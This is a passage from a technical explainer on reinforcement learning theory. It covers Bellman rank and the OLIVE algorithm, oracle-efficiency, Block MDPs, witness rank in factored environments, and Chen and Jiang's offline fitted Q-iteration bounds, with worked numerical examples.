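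Playing at random and reweighting the data also works in this setting and takes about Kᴴ/ε² episodes. For M = 5, K = 2 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 × 2ᴴ, while LSVEE's bound is 20,000 × H⁶. LSVEE's bound is still larger at H = 39 (7.0 × 10¹³ against 5.5 × 10¹³) but smaller at H = 40 (8.2 × 10¹³ against 1.1 × 10¹⁴). Including the constants moves the crossover to a larger H. With those in the paper's pseudocode, a single elimination step at H = 40 requires more than 10¹⁵ episodes.

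The theorem is valuable because it rules out exponential growth. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suspected that the bound was loose. For M = H = 1, where the problem reduces to choosing a single action after seeing an observation, about K log N/ε² samples suffice, whereas LSVEE's bound has K²/ε³. They left open whether a polynomial bound also holds when transitions are random, and whether an algorithm can avoid going through all N functions one by one.

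### Bellman rank

With random transitions, replaying a path leads to a probability mixture of up to M hidden states instead of a single one. There may be as many different mixtures as paths, so the argument that learning happens at most MH times no longer holds. Jiang and colleagues solved this by noticing that mixtures of M states form a space of only M dimensions.

They measure how far a function violates the Bellman equation on average. Take two functions f and g from the list. The learner follows g's policy up to step h and then takes the actions that f recommends. The *average Bellman error* of f under g is

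E_h(f, g) = average of [f(x_h, a_h) − r_h − f(x_{h+1}, a_{h+1})]

If f is Q*, this error is zero for every g and h. For each step h, the errors form an N × N matrix, with one row for each function f being tested and one column for each policy that brings the learner to step h. The *Bellman rank* is the largest rank among these H matrices.

In the robot's environment the rank is at most M, however long the list. The error of f under g is a weighted sum over hidden states,

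E_h(f, g) = Σ_s P(g's policy reaches s at step h) × (error of f in s)

so the matrix is the product of an N × M matrix of errors and an M × N matrix of probabilities. The following example has two hidden states, A and B, and four functions. The policies of f₁, f₂, f₃ and Q* reach A with probability 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and B otherwise.

| Function tested | Error in A | Error in B | Under f₁ | Under f₂ | Under f₃ | Under Q* |
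|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| f₃ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Q* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last four columns are the Bellman error matrix. Its rank is 2, and any two of its columns determine the others. This would still hold if the list contained a million functions.

The hidden-leaf tree lacks this redundancy. At the last step, a function that puts the better leaf in the wrong place has an error of 0.1 under policies that lead to the node just above that leaf, and zero error under nearly all other policies. Each node therefore adds a dimension, and for K = 2 and H = 20 the rank is 524,288, the number of states at the last step.

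Problems other than those with few hidden states can also have low Bellman rank. Jiang and colleagues show that in an ordinary Markov decision process, the rank is at most the number of states, or the rank of the transition matrix if that is smaller. They also show that in linear control problems with quadratic costs, it is at most d² + 1, where d is the number of values that describe a state.

### OLIVE

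The algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination (OLIVE), first uses one batch of episodes to estimate the total reward that each function predicts at the start. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick the remaining function with the highest predicted total and run its policy.
2. Estimate the function's average Bellman error at each step under its own policy. These errors add up to the difference between the predicted and the actual reward. If the sum is at most 5ε/8, output the policy.
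3. Otherwise choose a step h where the error is at least 5ε/(8H). Run the same policy again, but with a random action at step h.
4. Use these episodes to estimate the Bellman error at step h of every remaining function, and discard all functions with errors clearly different from zero.

Because the action in step 3 is random, the algorithm can test every function with one batch of episodes. It tests each function on the episodes where the random action matched the one that function selects, about one in K episodes. The number of episodes needed per round therefore grows with K and log N rather than with N.

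OLIVE never discards Q*, whose errors are all zero. The highest remaining prediction is therefore at least V*, up to sampling error, and a policy that achieves the predicted value is nearly optimal. Picking the highest prediction also protects against functions that have no Bellman error under their own choices but lead to bad policies. For example, if one action always gives reward 0 and another always gives reward 1, a function that predicts 0 for both and breaks ties in favour of the bad action has no such error. OLIVE does not choose this function, because Q* predicts a higher value.

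In the example above, suppose f₁ has the highest prediction. Running its policy reveals its error of 0.20, and the same data eliminate f₃. The function f₂ remains because it makes no error in state A. If f₂ now has the highest prediction, its policy visits B half the time and reveals an error of 0.20, so two rounds eliminate all three wrong functions.

The same argument works in general. If a new policy's mixture of hidden states were a linear combination of the mixtures from earlier rounds at the same step of the episode, the chosen function's error would be the same combination of its earlier errors. Those are all zero, since the function survived the earlier rounds, so its present error would be zero too. But step 3 applies only when the present error is nonzero. Each round therefore adds a new dimension, which limits the algorithm to M rounds for each step of the episode, or MH in total.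 For noisy estimates, Jiang and colleagues replace linear independence with an argument about volumes, which increases the bound by a logarithmic factor.

Each round takes about MKH²/ε² episodes times log N, so the total is of order

M² H³ K/ε² × log(N/δ)

OLIVE does not require deterministic transitions, because it only needs to reproduce a mixture of states, and running the same policy again does that. The table compares the two bounds with brute force for M = 5, K = 2 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

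| H | LSVEE | OLIVE | Brute force, Kᴴ/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 5.0 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁵ |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 4.0 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| 40 | 8.2 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 60 | 9.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

OLIVE's bound falls below brute force at H = 19, compared with H = 40 for LSVEE, although it grows with M² rather than M. For a single-step problem, OLIVE's bound matches the best possible rate, K log N/ε².

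### Avoiding a pass through the whole list

Both algorithms evaluate every function on the list, which is impossible for the lists of practical interest. For example, the number of neural networks with n neurons is exponential in n. Supervised learning faces the same difficulty in theory, but in practice gradient descent often finds a good network without trying every one. Theorists therefore ask whether reinforcement learning becomes fast given an *oracle*, a subroutine that solves standard optimization problems. An algorithm is *oracle-efficient* if it needs only polynomially many oracle calls and other operations.

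*On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) gives such an algorithm, VALOR, for deterministic hidden transitions. VALOR splits the list into candidate value functions and candidate policies, and stores a value for each state it has explored. For the consensus test, it calls an oracle to find the highest and lowest predictions at the new state among value functions that fit all the stored values. If these two predictions are close, all the value functions that fit must nearly agree at that state. This replaces N separate evaluations with two optimization problems, but the sample bound is weaker, of order M³H⁸K/ε⁵.

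They proved that OLIVE cannot be oracle-efficient unless P = NP. To choose its next policy, OLIVE must search over values and policies jointly, and this search is NP-hard even in Markov decision processes with a small number of visible states, where their oracles run in polynomial time. Other methods solve these processes quickly by dynamic programming, so the difficulty comes from OLIVE itself. Whether another algorithm could handle random hidden transitions remained open.

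### Exploration can be harder than prediction

Later work mostly concerns *Block MDPs*, where each observation can come from only one hidden state, as with the robot's images. The list now contains N candidate *decoders*, which map observations to hidden states. The natural oracle is regression, which predicts a label from an observation when the label's average depends only on the hidden state.

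Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) showed in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that regression is not enough in general. Their hardness results rest on cryptographic assumptions. One of their examples has two steps and a hidden bit that starts as a fair coin toss. One action flips the bit and the other leaves it unchanged. Each observation contains a random string, an encrypted copy of the hidden bit, and the sum, modulo 2, of three bits: the hidden bit, a secret function of the string, and a noise bit that is 1 with probability 1/2 − δ. The encrypted copy ensures that a decoder exists.

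A regression learner receives labels that carry information about the hidden bit, so it can subtract that bit and is left with the secret function and one noise bit. A reinforcement learner gets no labels and can only compare the two observations in an episode, which adds their noise bits together. With δ = 0.01 and perfect labels, the regression learner's noise equals 1 with probability 0.49. The reinforcement learner's combined noise equals 1 with probability 0.4998, which is much closer to a fair coin. Golowich and colleagues assume that the time needed to learn such a secret grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ as the noise approaches a fair coin. They build longer environments on the same principle and show that exploring them takes more time than regression, by a factor that can be any chosen polynomial in H, K, M and log N.

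They also explain why the 2016 setting is easier. In a Block MDP with deterministic transitions, each hidden state can be reached by a fixed sequence of actions. The learner can use regression to tell apart the observations that different sequences produce, and can drop sequences that lead to states already reached. Learning then reduces to ordinary regression. In the two-step example, the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after any fixed action, so comparing actions yields no useful labels.

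In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) studied Block MDPs with random transitions. They proved that, under a mild condition on the decoders, an oracle for regression on pairs of observations is both sufficient and necessary for finding policies that reach every hidden state about as often as possible. A typical regression task is to predict whether the second observation followed the first after a given action or came from a different episode. Their algorithm builds on the earlier HOMER, which Steier describes as learning the decoder by contrasting such pairs. If the learner may also return to any observation it has already seen, regression on single observations suffices.

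Block MDPs are a special case of *low-rank* processes, in which each transition probability is the inner product of two vectors of length d, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the single-observation oracle is too weak for low-rank processes, even when the learner can return to earlier observations. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for these processes that uses only supervised learning. The two results are compatible because the algorithm uses a stronger oracle, which must find a nearly best member of a whole class for any data distribution. The single-observation oracle only has to work when the labels follow one of the decoders.

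Earlier algorithms for this setting computed an optimal policy in each learned model. The best method known for doing this with supervised learning requires errors of order ε²/K²ᴴ, which is exponentially small in H. The 2026 algorithm only evaluates its current policy before improving it, and errors of order ε²/H² are small enough for that. It needs about H⁵d³K² log(N/δ)/ε² episodes when the reward at each step is at most 1. For the broader class of problems with low Bellman rank, Huang and colleagues still describe the existing algorithms as typically intractable.

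Deterministic transitions do not guarantee fast computation when the number of states is large. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies deterministic processes whose optimal values are linear in known features. Polynomially many samples are enough, but learning takes more than polynomial time unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) raises the lower bound to exponential time, assuming the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve the logic problem 3-SAT.

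The stronger result depends on an assumption that has since been refuted. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *Computational Complexity* that OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The proof is an algorithm that, according to Aaronson (2026), solves 3-SAT with n variables in roughly exp(n/√log n) time. It also refutes the randomized version of the hypothesis. The 2022 result with the weaker assumption still stands.

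Determinism does help under the stronger assumption of *linear Bellman completeness*, where the Bellman update maps every linear function of d known features to another. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, give an algorithm that needs only polynomial time and samples when the number of actions is finite, even if start states and rewards are random. They note that picking the most optimistic candidate, as OLIVE does, leads to intractable optimization problems even in this linear case. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) also relies on deterministic transitions, but assumes instead that the action values of every policy are linear in the features. Under linear Bellman completeness with random transitions, the fastest known algorithm takes time exponential in the number of actions.

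## Factored environments: where knowing models beats knowing values

LSVEE and OLIVE work from a list of candidate value functions and ignore models' predictions of the next state. This does no harm on the hidden-leaf list, because all its models have the same transitions. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) constructs a list on which algorithms that ignore these predictions need exponentially many episodes, while a learner that checks them can identify the true model in a single episode.

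### States made of separate variables

In a *factored* environment, a state consists of d variables with a few possible values each. The next value of a variable depends only on the action, the step number and a few of the current variables, called its *parents*. The probability of moving from state x to state x′ is therefore a product with one factor per variable:

P(x′ | x, a) = P₁(x′₁ | parents of variable 1, a) × … × P_d(x′_d | parents of variable d, a)

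With d = 20 variables of four values each, there are about 1.1 trillion possible states at every step. Suppose there are K = 2 actions and H = 22 steps. If each variable's next value depends only on its current value and the action, 20 × 22 × 2 × 4² = 14,080 probabilities describe all the transitions. If it depended on all 20 variables, the description would need about 3.9 × 10¹⁵.

### A secret that the last transition reveals

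In Sun and colleagues' family of environments, the variables take the values −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the two actions are −1 and +1. Every episode starts with all variables at 0. During the first d steps, each action sets the next variable, so the state records the actions so far. In one more transition, where the learner has no choice, each variable keeps its value if it matches a secret sequence at that position and changes to 2 if it does not. The final state earns a reward of 1 if it contains no 2, and 0 otherwise.

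An episode has H = d + 2 steps, and there are N = 2ᵈ models, one for each secret. The models are deterministic, share a reward function and differ only in the last transition. The paper's example has d = 2, H = 4 and the secret −1, −1. The last column is explained below.

| Actions | State at step 3 | State at step 4 | Reward | Value profile at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
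| −1, +1 | (−1, +1) | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| +1, −1 | (+1, −1) | (2, −1) | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| +1, +1 | (+1, +1) | (2, 2) | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose the learner takes the actions +1, −1 in its first episode, which ends in (2, −1). The first action was wrong and the second was right, so the secret must be −1, −1. The other three models predicted the final states (2, 2), (+1, −1) and (+1, 2). Since every model makes a different prediction, one episode eliminates all the wrong ones. The same holds with 20 variables and 1,048,576 models.

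### Value profiles

Sun and colleagues needed a definition of "model-free" to prove a lower bound for all such learners. Under an older definition by Strehl and colleagues, an algorithm is model-free if it stores much less than a full transition table. Sun and colleagues instead restrict the learner's information about states. Given a list of N functions, the *value profile* of a state x is the table of values f(x, a) for every function f on the list and every action a. A learner is *model-free* if it uses states only through their value profiles. It still has access to its actions and rewards, but it cannot distinguish two states with the same profile.

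LSVEE, OLIVE and VALOR all fit this definition because they evaluate candidate functions only at the observations they receive. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of Q*, also fits. So do policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases reward, because they can compute that direction from small differences between the values of neighbouring functions.

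In the example, the list contains four value functions, one for each possible secret. Each predicts a reward of 1 as long as the actions agree with its sequence, and 0 after the first disagreement. At step 3 in the state (+1, −1), the function for the sequence +1, −1 gives 1 and the other three give 0. This profile is the same whatever the true secret is, because the models agree on everything before the last transition. At step 4 all four functions equal the shared reward function, so every state that contains a 2 has the profile 0, 0, 0, 0. The model-free learner cannot distinguish (−1, 2), (2, −1) and (2, 2), so it cannot find out which of its actions were wrong.

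### The cost for a model-free learner

The proof compares this list with a second one, in which every wrong sequence leads to the same final state, (2, …, 2). The second list is a hidden-leaf problem without noise, so even a learner that sees the full state must try the sequences one after another. For any secret and any sequence of actions, the two lists produce the same rewards and value profiles, so a model-free learner behaves the same way on both. The lower bound for the second list therefore also applies to the factored one.

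If the secret is random and the learner outputs a single sequence after T episodes, it succeeds with probability at most (T + 1)/N. For H = 22 and N = 2²⁰, a success probability of 2/3 takes about 699,000 episodes.

The theorem of Sun and colleagues has two halves:

- A model-based algorithm that receives the list of models finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of episodes polynomial in H, 1/ε and log(1/δ).
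- Any model-free algorithm that receives the corresponding list of optimal value functions, and runs for a number of episodes that grows more slowly than 2ᴴ, has a shortfall above 1/2 with probability at least 1/3 in some environment of the family.

The fast learner needs both the full states and models that predict them. The second half holds even for a learner that knows all N models, as long as it sees states only through their profiles. A learner that sees the full states but knows only the candidate value functions cannot rule out the second list, where every learner is slow, because the two lists share those functions.

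### Testing models by their predictions

The general algorithm of Sun and colleagues resembles OLIVE but discards candidates by a stricter test, the *witnessed model misfit*. To measure the misfit of a model M′ at step h under some policy, the learner follows the policy up to step h, takes the action that is optimal according to M′, and compares the reward r and next state x′ with what M′ predicts. The comparison uses a class F of test functions g(x, a, r, x′):

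misfit = largest value, over g in F, of [average of g when M′ generates r and x′ − average of g in the real environment]

If F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, this is the *total variation distance* between the predicted and actual distributions, averaged over the states visited. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event.

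The average Bellman error comes from a single test function, g = r + V′(x′), where V′ is the optimal value function of M′. By the Bellman equation for M′, the model's predicted average of g is Q′(x, a), so the difference between the predicted and true averages is the average of Q′(x, a) − r − V′(x′). If F contains these test functions, the misfit is at least as large as the Bellman error. It can be much larger, because a model may predict the wrong next state and still predict the right value.

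The table below shows both quantities at the last transition of the example. For factored environments, Sun and colleagues sum the total variation distances of the separate variables. Here, that sum is the number of variables a model predicts wrongly.

| Candidate secret | Bellman error under −1, −1 | Under −1, +1 | Under +1, −1 | Under +1, +1 | Misfit under any policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
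| −1, −1 (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1, +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The Bellman errors form a matrix of rank 3 here, but the rank grows to 1,048,575 for d = 20. When OLIVE runs a wrong policy, it can discard only the function that policy came from. The misfits, however, are the same under every policy, so their matrix has rank 1 for any d, and a single batch of episodes is enough to identify all the wrong models.

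Each round is the same as in OLIVE, with models in place of value functions, until the learner finds a step where the most optimistic model has a large Bellman error. The learner then estimates the misfit of every remaining model at that step and discards those whose misfit exceeds a threshold.

The learner uses one batch of data to test every model against every test function, so the batch size grows with log N + log |F|. Sun and colleagues also remove the dependence on F. Before collecting any data, the learner keeps only the test functions that best separate some pair of models under the policy of a third. There are at most 2N³H of these, so the logarithm of their number is about three times log N.

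### Witness rank

The *witness rank* W limits the number of rounds. Each step h has a smallest rank among the matrices whose entries lie between κ times the Bellman error and the misfit, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The witness rank is the largest of these values over all steps. With κ = 1, the Bellman error matrix is one of the matrices considered, so the witness rank never exceeds the Bellman rank. In the example, the misfit matrix is also included, which lowers the witness rank to 1.

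The volume argument used for OLIVE limits the algorithm to about HW rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. The total number of episodes is of order

W² H³ K/(κ²ε²) × log(N/δ)

up to further logarithms. For κ = 1 this is OLIVE's bound with the witness rank in place of the Bellman rank. But N now counts models, and several models can share one optimal value function. If the list of models is much longer than the list of value functions, OLIVE may have the better bound.

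The witness rank is low for every factored environment with few parents per variable. In such an environment, the misfit is a sum with one term for each combination of a variable, an action and a setting of the variable's parents. Each term is the probability that the policy produces this setting, multiplied by the candidate's error in predicting the variable from it. The probability depends only on the policy and the error only on the candidate, so the rank is at most the number of combinations. With 20 variables of four values, one parent each and two actions, that is 20 × 2 × 4 = 160. This argument requires a random action at step h, because the optimal policy of a factored model may depend on all the variables at once. Using a random action worsens κ by a factor of K.

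If the learner knows the reward function and which variables are parents of which, it does not even need a finite list. Sun and colleagues prove a bound of order

d² L³ H K²/ε² × log(1/δ)

for the infinite class of all such models, where L is the number of probabilities in the description. This is polynomial but very loose. In their own family with d = 20 and ε = 1/2, it is about 4 × 10¹⁷ episodes before constants and logarithms, and it falls below 2ᵈ only from d = 76.

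The advantage also applies only to the number of samples, not to computation. Sun and colleagues know of no efficient way to pick the most optimistic remaining model, and finding the best policy in a factored environment is NP-hard even when the environment is fully known. Low witness rank also isn't necessary for learning from few samples. *Bilinear Classes* gives the counterexample of linear Bellman completeness, which allows learning from a polynomial number of samples without guaranteeing a low Bellman or witness rank.

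### How much depends on the definition of "model-free"

Sun and colleagues show that the lower bound fails if the list of value functions is extended by adding models with other reward functions, each of which gives a reward of 1 at the end unless a particular variable has a particular value. The added models are all wrong, but their value functions let the learner see the state. At the final state (2, −1), for example, the function for "variable 1 is not 2" gives 0, so the profile now reveals that variable 1 equals 2. With d = 20, the list grows from about 1 million models to 64 million, and a model-free learner needs one exploratory episode instead of hundreds of thousands.

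Sun and colleagues defend the original list as the smallest one that contains Q* for every environment in the family. That is a reasonable choice for a lower bound, but it means the theorem does not cover value-based learning with a class rich enough to reveal the state. A neural network that can represent many different value functions may well be such a class. In environments with few states, the list usually contains every possible function. The profile then always identifies the state, so the definition imposes no restriction.

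Chen and colleagues still use the older definition, which calls an algorithm model-free if it needs substantially less memory than a full model. A learner that reads the final state and stores the d correct actions needs far less memory than a transition table, and it solves the family after one episode. The separation therefore disappears for this family under the older definition.

Cheikhi and Russo (2024), in *On the Limited Representational Power of Value Functions*, call the value-profile definition vacuous in the problems they study, because enough value functions together determine the data. They still find that value-based methods can waste samples there, and they explain this differently. Suppose a state has d components that evolve independently, and the reward is a sum with one term per component. The value of a fixed policy is then also such a sum. But any transition probabilities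 can produce the same value function if the rewards are chosen to fit, so a class of value functions cannot represent the fact that the components are independent.

In simulations with five states per component, Cheikhi and Russo compared a model-based estimate with least-squares temporal difference learning, a standard method that fits a value function directly to recorded transitions. The value-fitting method's relative error grew rapidly with the number of components. Across five case studies, it was inefficient in exactly the three where the value functions lost information about the model. These experiments only evaluate fixed policies, so they support the general idea but do not test for an exponential gap in exploration.

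In *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) prove a more modest result that holds for any dataset from a deterministic environment with known rewards. A learner can keep the value functions of all models that fit the data, or all value functions on the list that satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. The first set is never larger than the second. After the episode +1, −1 in the example, the first set contains one function and the second contains three. If the list includes every possible transition function, the two sets are equal.

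They found a similar effect with neural networks in nine-cell mazes. The training data covered all mazes with one wall, but only the path to the goal in mazes with two walls. A network trained directly on these data failed in the two-wall mazes, while one trained on transitions from a learned model succeeded. When the data contained no two-wall mazes, both failed.

Another disadvantage of value functions is that they can be more complicated than the model. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this for a broad class of environments, measuring complexity by the size of constant-depth circuits. Sun and colleagues' theorem does not rely on this result, because their model-free learner receives a list that already contains Q*.

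Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023), in *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods*, object that the fast learner in the theorem has to know the family in advance. They construct a related family and a learner that does not know it in advance. In these environments, the agent sometimes reaches a rewarding final state by chance, and otherwise must find a secret sequence to reach it. The learner acts at random, picks a rewarding final state as its goal, and trains a model to predict which action was taken, given the current and final states. It then follows the predicted actions towards the goal. The number of episodes this takes is polynomial in H and 1/δ.

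Pinon and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order 2ᴴ for learners that see new states only through functions that treat all coordinates alike. These learners include standard model-free methods and some model-based ones, such as planning by tree search. Having a model is therefore not enough, and the learner must extract the relevant information from the states it reaches.

### Lists that stay expensive for model-based learners

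Despite this separation, learning from a finite list of models can take exponentially many episodes, as Sun and colleagues prove in the same paper. They modify the hidden-leaf tree so that the reward function is known and the last transition leads to a rewarding state with probability 1/2 + ε after the secret sequence and 1/2 after any other. There are Kᴴ⁻¹ models, and the class of test functions is equally large and meets the requirement that the misfit be at least the Bellman error. Every algorithm still needs a number of episodes proportional to Kᴴ⁻¹/ε².

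As in the factored family, these models have different transitions, but each wrong sequence rules out only one candidate secret. Access to full models and full states is therefore not enough to avoid needing exponentially many samples, and the witness rank of this list must be exponential in H.

A learner that has only recorded data may be unable to choose between even two models. *PAC Bounds for Imitation and Model-based Batch Learning* (Nair and Doshi-Velez, 2020) gives an example in which all the data come from an expert whose policy is within ε of the best. The two models differ only in the outcomes of actions that the expert never takes, so no amount of this data helps the learner tell them apart. Planning with the wrong model gives a poor policy, so a model-based learner succeeds with probability at most 1/2, even though copying the expert would have been good enough.

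## The best possible dataset does not help: Chen and Jiang's 2019 bound

In the last example, a modest number of records of the actions the expert never took would have been enough to tell the two models apart. But Chen and Jiang proved that some lists of Kᴴ models require exponentially many records even if the data is chosen in the best possible way, with full knowledge of the list but not of which model is true. They also proved that the number of records needed grows only with log N if the dataset covers the environment well.

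### Fitted Q-iteration

The dataset consists of n records (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state. The pairs (s, a) are independent draws from the *data distribution* μ. Like Lattimore and colleagues, Chen and Jiang use a discount factor γ instead of a horizon, and for γ = 0.95 rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps. Values still lie between 0 and 1. The *Bellman update* of a function f is now

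(Tf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of max f(s′, a′) over the next state s′

where the maximum is over the actions a′. Q* is the only function that this update leaves unchanged.

*Fitted Q-iteration* approximates the update by regression. The learner has a list F of N candidate value functions and starts with any f₀ in F. In round k it gives each record the target r + γ max f_{k−1}(s′, a′), and f_k is the function in F whose values f(s, a) have the smallest average squared distance from these targets. The average target for a given pair (s, a) is (Tf_{k−1})(s, a), so with enough data f_k should be close to Tf_{k−1}. An exact update shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, so with γ = 0.95, a hundred exact updates would leave 0.6 per cent of it. After the last round, the learner outputs the policy that takes the action with the highest value in each state. DQN, the neural-network method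 known for learning Atari games, is close to an incremental version of this procedure.

### Why the list must be closed under the update

Regression can find Tf_{k−1} only if it is on the list F. Otherwise the learner picks the best substitute on the list, and the next round starts from the wrong function. Bellman completeness, introduced earlier for the hidden-leaf tree, rules this out by requiring that Tf be in F for every f in F.

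Random transitions distort the seemingly simpler test of comparing each function with its own update and keeping the one that fits best. This test scores a function by the average of (f(s, a) − r − γ max f(s′, a′))² over the data. In the three-state example of the first section (without discounting), going left from Start leads to a state worth 0.7 with probability 0.8 and to one worth 0.2 otherwise. Q* predicts the average, 0.60, so its score on these records is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04. A wrong function that assigns 0.6 to every state and action scores 0 on the same records. More data do not help, because the 0.04 is the variance of the next state's value, not a sampling error.

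Chen and Jiang analyse a known correction that uses a second list of functions, G. For each f, the learner finds the function in G that best predicts f's targets and subtracts that function's squared error from f's score. If G contains Tf, this removes the variance and leaves only f's true Bellman error. The learner then picks the f with the lowest corrected score. This *minimax algorithm* needs Q* to be in F. It also needs Tf to be in G for every f in F, which is the general form of completeness. Fitted Q-iteration corresponds to the case G = F. It may oscillate forever, but if it converges, the function it converges to also solves the minimax problem.

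Completeness is a more awkward assumption than realizability. Adding functions to F cannot remove Q*, but it can break completeness, because the update of each new function must also be in F. Chen and Jiang illustrate how strong the condition is with *state abstraction*, where the learner sorts states into groups and F contains all functions that are constant on each group. This class is complete only if all states in a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. Realizability requires only that they have the same optimal values.

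### Measuring coverage

The *concentrability coefficient* C compares the dataset with everything that a policy could do. Choose any policy and any time step, and let ν(s, a) be the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at that step. Then C is the smallest number for which

ν(s, a) ≤ C × μ(s, a)

holds for all policies, time steps, states and actions. If the data never contain a pair that some policy can reach, C is infinite.

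In the three-state example there are six pairs of a state and an action. A policy can take either action in Start with probability 1, reach High with probability at most 0.8, and reach Low with probability at most 0.6. If each pair makes up one sixth of the dataset, the largest ratio is 1/(1/6) = 6, so C = 6. A better dataset has more records from Start and fewer from Low. The best achievable C is the sum of the six highest reaching probabilities,

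1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 4.8

Each pair's share of the data must be at least its highest reaching probability divided by C. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so C must be at least the sum of the highest reaching probabilities. Making each share proportional to the pair's highest reaching probability attains this minimum. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) proves the same identity for datasets with a separate distribution for each step, and calls the smallest achievable C the *coverability* of the environment.

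### The upper bound

For fitted Q-iteration with a complete list of N functions, Chen and Jiang prove that a number of records of order

C ln(N/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

is enough to find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The minimax algorithm has the same bound, except that the logarithm contains the product of the sizes of F and G.

The proof has four steps:

1. The regression makes the average squared difference between f_k and Tf_{k−1} over the data at most of order ln(N/δ)/n. This falls as 1/n and not as 1/√n because the correct answer is on the list, just as supervised learning needs fewer examples when some hypothesis makes no errors.
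2. No policy visits a pair more than C times as often as the data contain it. The average squared difference along any policy's path is therefore at most C times larger, and its square root is of order √(C ln(N/δ)/n).
3. The errors of successive rounds add up, but each round discounts the earlier ones by γ, so the total grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ).
4. A policy that trusts slightly wrong values may lose up to twice the error at every step, which contributes another factor of 2/(1 − γ).

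The shortfall is thus at most of order √(C ln(N/δ)/n)/(1 − γ)², and setting this equal to ε gives the bound.

For γ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 160,000. With N = 2²⁰, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.7 × 10⁸ × C records, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the length of the list raises the bound by only 4 per cent, the same proportion as in supervised learning. Whether the bound is useful therefore depends on whether C is reasonably small.

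### Theorem 4: the tree defeats every dataset

If a dataset omits the important actions, no algorithm can learn from it. Chen and Jiang considered this failure trivial, since one could blame whoever collected the data. Their Theorem 4 shows that learning can still fail even when the learner can choose any data distribution.

The theorem uses the hidden-leaf tree, whose Kᴴ models differ only in which leaf has the slightly better coin. Chen and Jiang set the depth H to 1/(1 − γ), rounded down, so that discounting does not make the final reward negligible. For γ = 0.95 and K = 2, the tree has depth 20 and 1,048,576 leaves. The reward for the 20th action is multiplied by 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38, so if the coins have biases 0.5 and 0.6, choosing a wrong leaf lowers the expected discounted reward by about 0.038. As γ approaches 1, the tree deepens, but the discount factor on the final reward tends to 1/e,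 about 0.37.

The learner also receives lists F and G that satisfy both assumptions of the upper bound. F contains the optimal value function of every model. G contains every function that results from applying the Bellman update of one model to the optimal value function of another. Whichever model is true, F contains its Q*, and G contains the true update of every function in F. Since G has at most one function for each pair of models, the logarithms of the sizes are

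ln |F| = H ln K and ln |G| ≤ 2H ln K

or 13.9 and at most 27.7 in the example. The lists reveal only that the true model belongs to the family, which the learner knew already.

The rest of the proof compares two kinds of learner. From the 2016 argument, a learner that explores the tree freely needs a number of episodes proportional to Kᴴ/ε². Now take any data distribution μ and any algorithm that learns from a dataset. An exploring learner can imitate this combination:

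1. It draws a pair (s, a) from μ.
2. It plays the actions that lead to s, which it knows because the transitions are known and deterministic, and then takes a.
3. It writes down the reward and the next state as one record, and starts a new episode.
4. After n episodes, it gives the n records to the algorithm and outputs the resulting policy.

The imitator outputs a good policy exactly as often as the original algorithm does. So if some dataset and algorithm together needed fewer records than the 2016 bound allows, the imitator would be an exploring learner that violates the bound. In the example, the learner needs more than 1.46 million records to succeed with probability above 2/3. No combination of dataset and algorithm can have a sample complexity polynomial in K, 1/(1 − γ), ln |F|, ln |G|, 1/ε and 1/δ.

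The data distribution is chosen after the family but before the secret leaf, so it can depend on the family but not on the leaf. If it could depend on the secret leaf, the dataset could contain only records from the better leaf, and the learner could identify that leaf without looking at any rewards.

### C is exponential for every dataset on the tree

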